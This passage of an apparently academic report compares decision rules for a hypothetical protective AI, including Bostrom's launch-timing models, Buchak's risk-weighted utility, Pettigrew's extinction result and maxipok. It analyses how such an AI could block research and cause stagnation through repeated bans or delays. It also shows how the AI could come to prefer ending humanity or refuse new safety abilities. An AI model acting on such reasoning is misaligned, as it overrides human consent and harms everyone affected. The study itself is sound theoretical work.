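The 97% figure comes from valuing the thousandth extra year of life as much as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and adds diminishing returns with a γ of 0.26. This γ applies to a person's whole stock of future life-years, discounted and adjusted for quality, so it measures something different from Jones's. It comes from health-economics studies of how people value different lengths of life. In this function, a γ of 1 or more would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk would be acceptable.

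The effect on the limit is modest. If the only choice is to launch now or never, Bostrom's assumptions give the following limits:

| Assumptions about extra life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| All life-years count equally | 97% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 72% |
| Also, diminishing returns with γ = 0.26 | 61% |

Discounting lowers the limit far more than curvature does. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the picture. That is right for the values of γ he tests, 0.15 to 0.35, but not for every value the function allows. At γ = 0.9, the last limit would be 12%.

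The 0.26 figure also may not capture how people feel about such gambles. Before discounting, it implies that someone should accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. A person who refuses the coin flip would probably refuse that too. The studies behind the figure also concern ordinary lifespans, and there is little reason to expect the same curve to continue for another 1,300 years.

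### When waiting makes the launch safer

A launch can usually be delayed rather than abandoned, and safety research may lower its risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, existing people have a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of delay, while the risk of the launch falls by a fixed proportion. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit of another year's safety work outweighs the deaths during that year.

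The acceptable risk then falls sharply as safety work becomes more effective. Without discounting or diminishing returns, existing people should launch once the risk has fallen to 69% if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. They should wait until the risk reaches 19% if safety work removes 10% a year, and 3% if it removes half.

Curvature again makes only a moderate difference. In the version with discounting and a better life after launch, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. A risk-neutral person would wait 6.7 years and launch at a risk of about 25%. With γ at 0.26, a person would wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of 21%.

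Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the dangerous system is built, when researchers can test the system itself. In his models, the best course is therefore often to develop rapidly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret or military programmes.

### The dispute over Bostrom's assumptions

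The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation ignores future generations and most of what existing people want, since people care about more than their own years of healthy life. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

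Readers made similar complaints in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a broader view and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. He answered the point about children by saying that people also love their parents, whose interests favour an earlier launch. The paper suggests that these two concerns roughly cancel. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

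That concession matters because a small concern for later generations changes the results a good deal. One reader reran the basic timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008.

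This is because delay harms individuals much more than it harms humanity. Each year, 2.5% of existing people die, but the species faces only the background existential risk, which is presumably far lower. Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder based on the interests of humanity as a whole. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety equals the background risk.

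Bostrom notes that the risk x could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A lottery that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then get the same score as a 97% chance of extinction. Most people would find the lottery monstrous, but it would leave a few hundred million people to carry on the species. The calculation leaves out this difference because it doesn't count people who have not been born yet.

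Other readers questioned the list of possible outcomes. Several thought that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait. One pointed out that an AI might leave many people in inescapable servitude, which could be worse than death. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of life is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

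Häggström's remaining objection concerns consent. He thinks the agreement of a solid majority is a reasonable minimum, though he does not ask for everyone's, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not discuss consent. In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it would not entitle anyone, human or machine, to act on the result without consent.

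### Why the old, the sick and the poor should accept more risk

People with the same attitude to risk can still have good reason to want different thresholds. Someone with ten years left has less to lose than someone with sixty, and can't wait as long for a safer launch. With future years discounted at 3% and no improvement in the quality of life, Bostrom's assumptions give a now-or-never limit of 76% for the first person and 34% for the second.

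People in poor health or misery also lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. Bostrom therefore argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier launch dates, judged by their own interests alone. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would favour an earlier launch for everyone.

Jones reaches the same conclusion about wealth from diminishing returns in consumption. With γ at 2, an American who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption and should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for growth of 10%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times her own annual consumption and should accept no more than 0.8%. These figures assume that growth would raise both people's consumption by the same percentage, which poor people have reason to doubt.

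The difference by age would widen if life beyond about seventy added little value. The young would then risk losing a normal lifespan for little extra gain, while the old would have little to lose. Having had less of a normal lifespan, the young would also count as worse off, so giving extra weight to the worst off would tend to favour a later launch. Bostrom rejects this view because old age seems unappealing largely on account of illness and loneliness, which a successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have left, but not that they would want centuries more.

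### What carries over to a protective AI

Jones and Bostrom both model the decision to deploy an advanced AI, where the danger comes from the AI itself. A protective AI would already exist and would be deciding whether to let people do other risky things, so it could not adopt the 35% and 97% figures as thresholds.

The tolerable risk would probably be lower under the protective AI, because the AI could provide many of the benefits itself. Suppose it has already halved the death rate and raised growth to 10% a year. In Jones's model, a new activity that offered infinite consumption would then justify a risk of at most 1.9% if γ is 2, and 0.5% if γ is 3. If the AI had instead frozen consumption at today's level and left the death rate alone, these limits would be 14.3% and 7.7%, so an overly strict AI would give people good reasons to demand dangerous exceptions.

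The tolerable risk also depends on what kind of gain an activity offers. For people who are already comfortable, more wealth is worth only a small risk, but more years of healthy life could be worth a large one, at least in models that count only individual deaths. This can hold even when consumption has diminishing returns. An AI designed to be cautious only about wealth might therefore still accept a one in four chance of extinction for a medical breakthrough.

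Finally, an activity that passes the test today may still be worth postponing if the AI expects to make it much safer soon. Bostrom warns that such postponements could repeat. If the people who set the date are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference may have replaced them. Competition would probably end the delays eventually, but a single dominant actor could keep postponing indefinitely. A protective AI would be such an actor, and it could cause permanent stagnation through a series of delays that each looked sensible at the time.

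## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability. This can make a planner cautious even when the utility function is linear. In the running example, it can cut the tolerable risk of extinction by half or more. Under some assumptions, it can also rank extinction above survival.

### How the rule works

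In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) introduces the rule with a choice between a dull, stable job and a risky start-up. The job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7).

Expected utility is usually found by multiplying each utility by its probability. The same total comes from starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. The start-up guarantees 1, has an 80% chance of adding at least 3 to that, a 30% chance of adding another 2 and a 1% chance of adding a final 1:

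1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

An expected-utility maximiser therefore joins the start-up, though only just. REU applies the risk function r to each of those probabilities first. With r(p) = p², the sum becomes

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

and the stable job is clearly better. With r(p) = √p, which favours the better outcomes, the start-up scores 4.88.

In general, if the possible utilities run from u₁ (the worst) to uₙ (the best), and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ,

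REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If it is a straight line, REU is the same as expected utility. If it is convex, as p² is, the person is risk-avoidant, and an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. With r(p) = p², a 20% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for the same chance of the best outcome.

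### The thresholds it permits

In the running example, V is the value of the future without the activity, and V′ is its value if the activity causes no catastrophe. An AI using REU permits the activity when

r(1 − x) > V/V′

If the risk function is a power, r(p) = p^k, the risk threshold is 1 − (V/V′)^(1/k).

| Risk function | Highest x for a gain from 100 to 110 | Highest x for a gain from 100 to 200 |
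|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 9.1% | 50% |
| p^1.5 | 6.2% | 37% |
| p² | 4.7% | 29% |
| p^2.6 | 3.6% | 23% |
| p³ | 3.1% | 21% |

When x is small, (1 − x)^k is close to 1 − kx, so an exponent of k divides the limit by about k. Squaring the probabilities therefore roughly halves the limit for the smaller gain. The approximation is less accurate for the larger gain, where squaring lowers the limit from 50% to 29% rather than to 25%.

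A much higher exponent than those in the table is hard to justify. Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, translates this into r(0.5) = 1/6, which means an exponent of about 2.6 for a power function. An AI with that attitude would still accept a 3.6% chance of extinction for a future that is 10% better.

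Yet even an exponent of 2 implies a lot of caution in everyday life. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on the attitudes to risk that AI agents should have, considers an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200, which has an expected value of 50 but a risk-weighted value of −25. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) point out that a person with this risk function would refuse to stake $100 on a coin flip even for a prize of $299, if every dollar mattered equally to them, which they consider pretty extreme. Someone whose risk function makes them seem timid about small bets can therefore be fairly relaxed about existential risk.

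REU doesn't prevent fanaticism either. If the gain in the running example is two million instead of 200, the threshold under p² is 99.3%, because the risk function shrinks a small chance of survival without removing it. The general definition allows a function that stays at zero until p reaches 0.99, and an AI using it would never accept more than a 1% risk. But that AI would also give no weight to any benefit less than 99% likely, which goes far beyond Buchak's limit.

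### How this differs from curved utility

The running example can't show whether an AI has a risk function or a curved utility function. An AI that maximised the expected square root of the future's value would have the same thresholds as the p² row, since (1 − x)√V′ exceeds √V exactly when (1 − x)²V′ exceeds V.

The reasons behind the two attitudes differ, however. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a favourite book and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he must be averse to risk. The gambler replies that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, but the second and third copies are worth almost nothing to him. Another person might turn down the same bet because they dislike gambling, however much they wanted the extra copies.

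Ordinary caution about small sums is also hard to explain by curved utility alone. Stefánsson and Bradley cite a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person who, whenever her wealth is below $300,000, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125. If she refuses solely because of the curve of her utility function, then at a wealth of $290,000 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion.

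A known amount of value elsewhere does not affect an REU comparison, because adding the same number to every outcome leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. This matters in practice for a protective AI. Learning of a happy civilisation in another galaxy might make it careless about Earth if it used a ceiling on total value, but not if it used a risk function.

Maurice Allais devised two choices that show the difference most clearly. In the first, option A gives $1 million for certain, while option B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C gives a 10% chance of $5 million, option D gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and both give nothing otherwise. Many people prefer A to B but C to D.

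No utility function can produce both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.1 times the utility of $5 million, and preferring C to D means that it is less.

A risk function can produce a preference for A over B and for C over D. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9901, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.0121. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

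An AI with this risk function could face the same pattern when deciding whether to permit some research. Suppose there is an 89% chance that the decision makes no difference. In the other 11%, forbidding the research leads to a future worth 100. Permitting it leads to extinction one time in eleven, and otherwise to a future worth 200.

If the future is worth 100 in the cases where the decision makes no difference, forbidding scores 100 and permitting scores 99.01, so the AI forbids the research. If an asteroid will have killed everyone in those cases instead, forbidding scores 1.21 and permitting scores 2, so the AI permits the research. An AI that maximised expected value would permit it either way.

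So the REU verdict depends on what happens in circumstances that the decision can't affect, which violates the sure-thing principle. Defenders of REU think this is sensible, because forbidding the research guarantees a decent future in the first case, while no option guarantees anything in the second.

### The case for REU

Expected utility theory lets people set their own values for outcomes and make their own estimates of the probabilities. Buchak thinks they must also decide how much weight to give the worse possibilities relative to the better ones. On this view, weighting each outcome by its probability alone is also an attitude to risk. That attitude may be reasonable, but pursuing one's aims consistently doesn't require it.

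Buchak supports the view with a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If a person's preferences satisfy a weaker set of axioms than expected utility requires, that person chooses as if maximising REU with a unique risk function. The dispute between the theories is therefore about the extra axioms. Buchak also argues that REU doesn't commit people to accepting sure losses, as departures from expected utility are often said to do.

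A review of *Risk and Rationality*, the book in which Buchak developed the theory, lists three possible responses to the Allais choices. We can give up expected utility theory, as Buchak does, call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes in more detail, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million counts as worse than simply winning nothing. Mogensen traces the third response to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa and gives the wish to avoid regret as an example. But regret can't explain caution about extinction, because nobody would be left to feel it.

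The evidence about people's reasons is mixed. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) describes two experiments from 1968 in which Kenneth MacCrimmon asked subjects to choose between the Allais gambles and then to pick the more logical of two written arguments. In both, roughly 40% made the Allais choices. The argument for those choices appealed to the safety of the certain million, and 80% picked it in one experiment and 50% in the other.

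The philosopher James M. Joyce thinks the choices could instead result from two errors, overvaluing losses and letting the description of a problem change what one regards as a loss. In a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 subjects made choices of the Allais type, and seven of those 14 explained both their choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. A sample of seven can't settle much, but Buchak needs to show only that some people reason as she describes and that they aren't mistaken to do so.

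### Background uncertainty

Thoma and Weisberg object that REU gives different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. With r(p) = p², for example, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9. The two lower outcomes, taken as a gamble of their own, score 1/4, but replacing them with a single outcome worth 1/4 lowers the whole gamble's score to 4/9. Expected utility would give the same answer either way.

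Buchak accepts that REU applies only to final outcomes, which must specify everything the person cares about. But a million dollars is not a final outcome, since a new millionaire may still fall ill or make a lifelong friend. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize in the Allais choices with a bell curve of possible lives. On a scale where $1 million is worth 1, they give each curve a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², A, the "safe" million, now scores 0.887 and B scores 0.900, so REU no longer favours A. No other exponent they tried, from 1 to 10, restored both of the usual preferences.

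Narrower curves do restore the Allais preferences, but a standard deviation of 0.1 would make it practically certain that life with the million turns out better than the life one expected without it. Buchak replies that the curves should be skewed, because a millionaire's life will probably go well but has a small chance of going badly. With skewed curves, and with $5 million worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, the p² weighting restores the Allais preferences at a spread of 0.17. But 0.17 is the curves' scale parameter. Their standard deviation is about 0.106, barely more than the 0.1 that Buchak agrees is too narrow.

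Her other reply is stronger. People asked about the Allais choices are supposed to take the prizes at face value, as they would in any thought experiment, and the theory correctly describes their reasoning when they do. If real life is more complicated, they may be wrong to apply that reasoning to it, but the reasoning is still sound. This reply saves REU as a theory of rationality but makes it less important in practice. As Thoma and Weisberg note, Buchak herself observes that, on plausible assumptions, people who maximise REU and people who maximise expected utility make nearly the same choices once they take everything into account. In *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019), Thoma argues that much the same is true of agents who evaluate long courses of action as a whole.

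Background uncertainty does less to weaken REU's caution about extinction, because no later good luck can make up for the loss, whereas a person who loses a million dollars may still have a good life. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, still averaging 100. If the activity adds 10 in either case, the threshold under p² rises from 4.7% to 6.1%, closer to the 9.1% threshold under expected value. It rises because the uncertain future is worth only 75 under REU, which makes a gain of 10 relatively larger. If the activity instead adds 10% to the future's value in either case, the threshold stays at 4.7%.

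### Are attitudes to risk a kind of desire?

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that the Allais choices can be rational and that curved utility doesn't explain them, but disagree about what a risk function represents. Buchak says it measures how a person arranges the pursuit of their aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that someone who would rather have $5 than an even chance of $10 will hedge bets and avoid gambles, and so will try to make the world fit that preference. On the usual account, this is what makes an attitude a desire.

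In their own theory, people can care about chances as well as outcomes. A person may value a 50% chance of $100 less than half as much as $100 itself, even if every dollar is worth the same to them. They may also care more about raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% than from 10% to 11%, which explains the Allais choices without a separate risk function.

The two theories can give identical thresholds for a gamble with only two outcomes, but they can differ when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine one coin known to be fair and another that has either two heads or two tails. Most people are equally confident that each will land heads, but would pay more to bet on the fair one. REU assigns the two bets the same value, while a theory in which people care about chances can assign the bet on the fair coin a higher value. Some philosophers regard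 the preference for the fair coin as irrational, so they would count REU's equal valuation in Buchak's favour.

Existential risks usually resemble the second coin. When experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, they may be unsure whether the activity is harmless or very dangerous. They rarely mean that a well-understood process causes a catastrophe in 5% of cases. An AI using REU would treat their estimate like a known 5% chance, and its designers would have to decide whether they wanted that.

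Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also allows different attitudes to risk for different goods. A gambler who is risk-neutral about money may be extremely careful with his health. A protective AI could likewise weigh chances of economic growth by their probability while giving extra weight to any chance of extinction.

### When survival is the gamble

So far, this report has treated extinction as the worst possible outcome. If some futures are worse than extinction, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can make extinction look preferable to the risks of survival. Pettigrew (2022) builds a model to show this in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Longtermists hold that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future, and they usually argue for this by comparing expected values. Pettigrew keeps their view of what is good, measures value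 as total human pleasure minus pain, and changes only the decision rule.

The model has four possible futures. Its unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
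| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable, perhaps because a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" that makes extinction less likely, or give to a "Quiet End Foundation" that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by the same amount, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. The text of Pettigrew's 2022 draft gives this amount as one in 10,000, but its formulas and table use one in 100,000, and only the smaller figure fits the results.

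The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value of the options. A gift to it adds about a billion units of expected value, because it makes the long happy future slightly more likely, and that future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one. By comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around 7,000 years of life at a lower level of happiness.

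If r(p) = p^k and k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew calls this degree of risk aversion moderate. A birdwatcher with an exponent of 1.5 would be roughly indifferent between seeing 35 new species for certain and having a 50% chance of seeing 100.

The reversal depends much more on the sharp fall in the decision weight of a very unlikely good outcome than on greater concern about misery. At an exponent of 1.5, the weight of the miserable future rises only from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, less than a three-hundredth of its probability. The gift to the Happy Future Fund then gains about 5 million units from the long happy future and 1.5 million from the mediocre one, but loses 15 million from the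 miserable one.

Pettigrew finds that for exponents of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation ranks above the Happy Future Fund whatever the initial probability of extinction, and even if the gift has a much larger or smaller effect. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't help the case for survival, because they could suffer in a bad future as well as flourish in a good one. Art, science and other achievements could restore the usual ranking, but only if they multiplied the value of the long happy future by about 2.5 at an exponent of 1.5, or by about 8 at an exponent of 1.6.

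People's wish for humanity to continue doesn't clearly help either. Pettigrew thinks they want it to continue in a way that is good on balance, so a miserable future would frustrate that wish too.

The model's ranking is less robust than its precise numbers suggest, because it also depends on the value assigned to the mediocre future. That future has a 99% probability but is worth only as much as a decade of excellent life for 10 billion people. If it were worth a century of such life, the Happy Future Fund would come first again at an exponent of 1.5. At an exponent of 2, the mediocre future would have to be worth slightly more than a century for the Fund to come first. The chance of misery also matters, since at an exponent of 2 the case for the Quiet End Foundation disappears if the miserable future is somewhat less likely than 1 in 100 million.

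Pettigrew leaves open what to conclude from this result, and does not recommend hastening extinction. He says many readers will take it as a reason to reject the longtermists' account of value or their consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters in deciding what to do. The result could equally count against REU. Pettigrew's further claim, that even people who are not risk-averse should choose this way, depends on whose attitudes to risk a decision-maker should use.

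### Reducing misery directly

Fear of terrible futures is a reason to prevent them, but ending humanity is only one way to do that. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, it may be more effective to work against permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. Shifting a given amount of probability from misery to a middling or happy future is better than shifting it to extinction. This holds for every attitude to risk, because every REU maximiser prefers a gamble that replaces a bad outcome with a better one.

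The argument assumes that direct efforts to prevent misery can reduce its chance as much as ending humanity would. But extinction would remove every later threat at once, whereas a defeated tyranny might return in a thousand years. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that trying to cause extinction would probably make misery more likely. They doubt that humanity would ever end voluntarily. Even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement accepts that this would require everyone to comply, with no accidents. Realistic attempts would therefore involve violence or dangerous technology, and could leave survivors in a worse world. Advanced AI, for example, might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

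The peaceful and painless Quiet End Foundation is thus useful for testing a decision rule, but a poor guide to what anyone could do. This defeats the practical conclusion but not the theoretical one, since REU would still favour a painless extinction in Pettigrew's model if that were the only alternative to leaving things as they are.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find a stranger consequence of the theory. Suppose two inhabited planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias worth −100 each, and otherwise both become utopias worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², each planet's prospects score slightly below 0, the value of an empty planet. A risk-averse humanity will therefore end itself, and must choose when. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that it will first gain the ability to prevent civilisation on the other planet.

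Ending humanity at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although waiting looks sensible for anyone who considers the other planet's prospects unacceptable. Waiting halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia there, but it cuts the weight of utopia by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12, and the weight of dystopia by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.28.

An AI that used REU could therefore have a reason to refuse a new ability to prevent the risks it was trying to avoid. Earlier work had shown that REU can also give people reasons to refuse free information. Both effects would be worrying in a system meant to study dangers and prepare for them.

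### A protective AI that could fail

A system powerful enough to prevent extinction from any cause would also be powerful enough to keep people miserable forever if it had the wrong goals or the wrong people controlled it. That outcome could be worse than extinction.

Suppose light supervision leaves a 5% chance of extinction and otherwise gives a future worth 100. Tight control cuts the chance of extinction to 1%, but adds a 2% chance that the AI fails and locks in a future worth −100. Both options have an expected value of 95. With r(p) = p², light supervision scores 90.25 and tight control scores 90.13, so REU favors light supervision only slightly. When every bad outcome is unlikely, squaring the probabilities roughly doubles the weight of each bad outcome and leaves their weights relative to each other almost the same.

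The value assigned to misery therefore matters more here than the shape of the risk function. If the locked-in future were worth −300, the expected value of tight control would fall to 91, and both rules would clearly favour light supervision.

The risk function matters a great deal when misery is a substantial possibility. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival leads either to a future worth 100 or to a locked-in future worth −100. An AI that maximises expected value would rate extinction above survival only if the chance of misery were more than 50%. Under REU, the threshold falls to 29% with r(p) = p², and to 23% with an exponent of 2.6. An AI that seriously doubted its own reliability could therefore prefer extinction while still thinking a good future much more likely than a bad one. Designers who chose REU to make the AI safer would have given it a reason to end humanity at a lower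 chance of misery.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's argument suggests better ways to deal with that doubt. The AI could give up some of its power, let people correct it or accept a date for handing over control, as in Goertzel's proposal for an AI Nanny. Any of these would be better than extinction if it reduced the chance of misery by as much and left humanity with a decent future. But the AI would consider them only if its rule accounted for how bad each catastrophe would be. Tight control lowers the total probability of existential catastrophe from 5% to 3%, so an AI that looked only at that total would choose it even if the locked-in future were worth −300.

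## Rules that put survival first

An AI that considers only the total probability of existential catastrophe follows maxipok, a rule Bostrom stated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this rule, an agent pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

The argument for putting survival first rests on the size of the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom noted that the galaxies humanity might reach will last for billions of years. Settling them ten million years late would lose less than 1% of that time, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than arriving ten million years earlier. Bostrom concluded that for a risk-neutral utilitarian, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

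The future's potential value is a strong argument against risking it for a temporary gain, such as getting a technology sooner, but not against risking it for a permanent gain, whose value also grows with the future. Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and accepted that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end.

### Every outcome worth 1 or 0

Maxipok gives the same ranking as maximising expected value when all OK futures are equally good and all existential catastrophes equally bad. If each OK outcome has a value of 1 and each catastrophe a value of 0, an option with probability P of an OK outcome has an expected value of P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P, which is what maxipok maximises.

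Under maxipok, forbidding the activity in the running example scores 1 and permitting it scores 1 − x, so the risk threshold is zero however large the gain. Adding a risk function would not change this. With only two values, the risk-weighted score is r(P), where P is the probability of an OK outcome, and r(P) rises whenever P does (unless r is flat somewhere). People who follow maxipok can therefore disagree about how much weight to give the worst outcomes and still make the same choices.

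Maxipok avoids the strangest gambles that expected value permits. An AI using it would refuse the first round of Cowen's double-or-nothing game and any prize that came with a higher chance of extinction. But it would also give up almost anything for safety. It would halve the value of every good future to remove a one in a trillion chance of extinction, as long as what remained still counted as OK.

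### Why maxipok does not recommend unlimited protection

Permanent stagnation is also an existential catastrophe, so an AI that follows maxipok has to count the risk that its own restrictions will cause stagnation. The table gives invented probabilities as bans are added one at a time.

| Policy | Extinction | Permanent stagnation | OK outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 10% | 0% | 90% |
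| Ban the most dangerous experiments | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Also ban the research that leads up to them | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| Also ban the equipment trade and private discussion | 1% | 30% | 69% |

If the research ban is already in force, the AI should lift it. Doing so doubles the chance of extinction but lowers the chance of stagnation by a larger amount, so the probability of an OK outcome rises from 93% to 95%. Freedom matters to the AI here only as a way of avoiding stagnation. If the ban had carried a 2% chance of stagnation instead of 5%, the AI would have kept it, however much people wanted the research.

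The result also depends on what counts as stagnation. Under the loss-of-potential definition, a freeze that later generations could lift is not a catastrophe, even if they almost certainly never would. The third column then no longer counts, and the strictest policy has a 99% chance of an OK outcome, so the AI bans private discussion.

### Where acceptable ends

A future has to either count as an existential catastrophe or not, but the definition of the term is imprecise. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that no facts settle what humanity's "potential" means. It also questions the word "permanent", which excludes a civilisation that is crippled for a billion years and then recovers.

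Any sharp line between futures that are OK and those that are not leads to odd choices near it. If the line is at 20 on the running example's scale, maxipok ranks a policy that guarantees a future worth 21 above one with a 99% chance of a future worth 100 and a 1% chance of a future worth 19. Only the first policy is certain to be OK, but the second policy's worst result is only slightly lower.

Raising the line doesn't make the AI more careful. If a hundred billion people lived in freedom and happiness around one star for as long as it lasted, most people would call that a triumph. But it would leave almost all of the reachable universe unused, so an AI with a demanding view of humanity's potential would count it as a catastrophe and score it 0. The AI would then prefer a 0.1% chance of settling the galaxies and a 99.9% chance of extinction to a guarantee of the happy solar system. An AI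 following Maxipok is thus extremely cautious with futures above the line, but it would risk any future below the line for a small chance of getting above it.

### Related rules and what they require

Economists and regulators had rules that put disaster first long before anyone applied the idea to existential risk. These rules need different information.

| Rule | What the decision-maker must supply |
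|---|---|
| Roy's safety first | A disaster level, and the probability of ending up below it |
| Cap on the probability of disaster | The same, plus a maximum acceptable probability and the value of each outcome |
| Maximin | A list of the possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst |
| Precautionary principle | A standard for which threats are serious and credible enough to act on |

Roy's rule, published in *Econometrica* in July 1952, is maxipok with the investor's disaster level in place of existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense for some goals. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) applies it to savers who want to complete a fixed schedule of withdrawals. By this measure, finishing with one dollar left is as good as finishing with a million, which is reasonable if the money was only meant to fund the withdrawals.

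The rule is also easy to apply when returns follow a bell curve, since the probability of disaster then depends only on their average and spread. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts it to returns with other distributions. An investor can estimate those distributions from past prices, but human extinction has no past cases, so a protective AI would have to estimate its probability some other way.

Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, describes a farming household's disaster level as the income it needs to avoid severe consequences, such as having to sell the water buffalo and then being unable to prepare the land. If the traditional technique is unlikely to bring in that much, a new one may be safer, though economists often assume that poor farmers avoid new techniques because they are too risky. In the Philippine case Roumasset studied, fear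 of loss did not explain low use of fertiliser. An AI could make the same mistake as those economists if it treated existing technology as the safe option.

### A cap with value maximised below it

Under a risk cap, the AI rejects any option with more than, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe and picks the best of the rest by expected value. The risks it accepts still accumulate over many decisions. A separate problem, which Arzac (1974) points out in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, is that no increase in expected wealth, however large, can compensate for a tiny increase in risk above the cap. This conflicts with the continuity and independence axioms behind expected utility theory.

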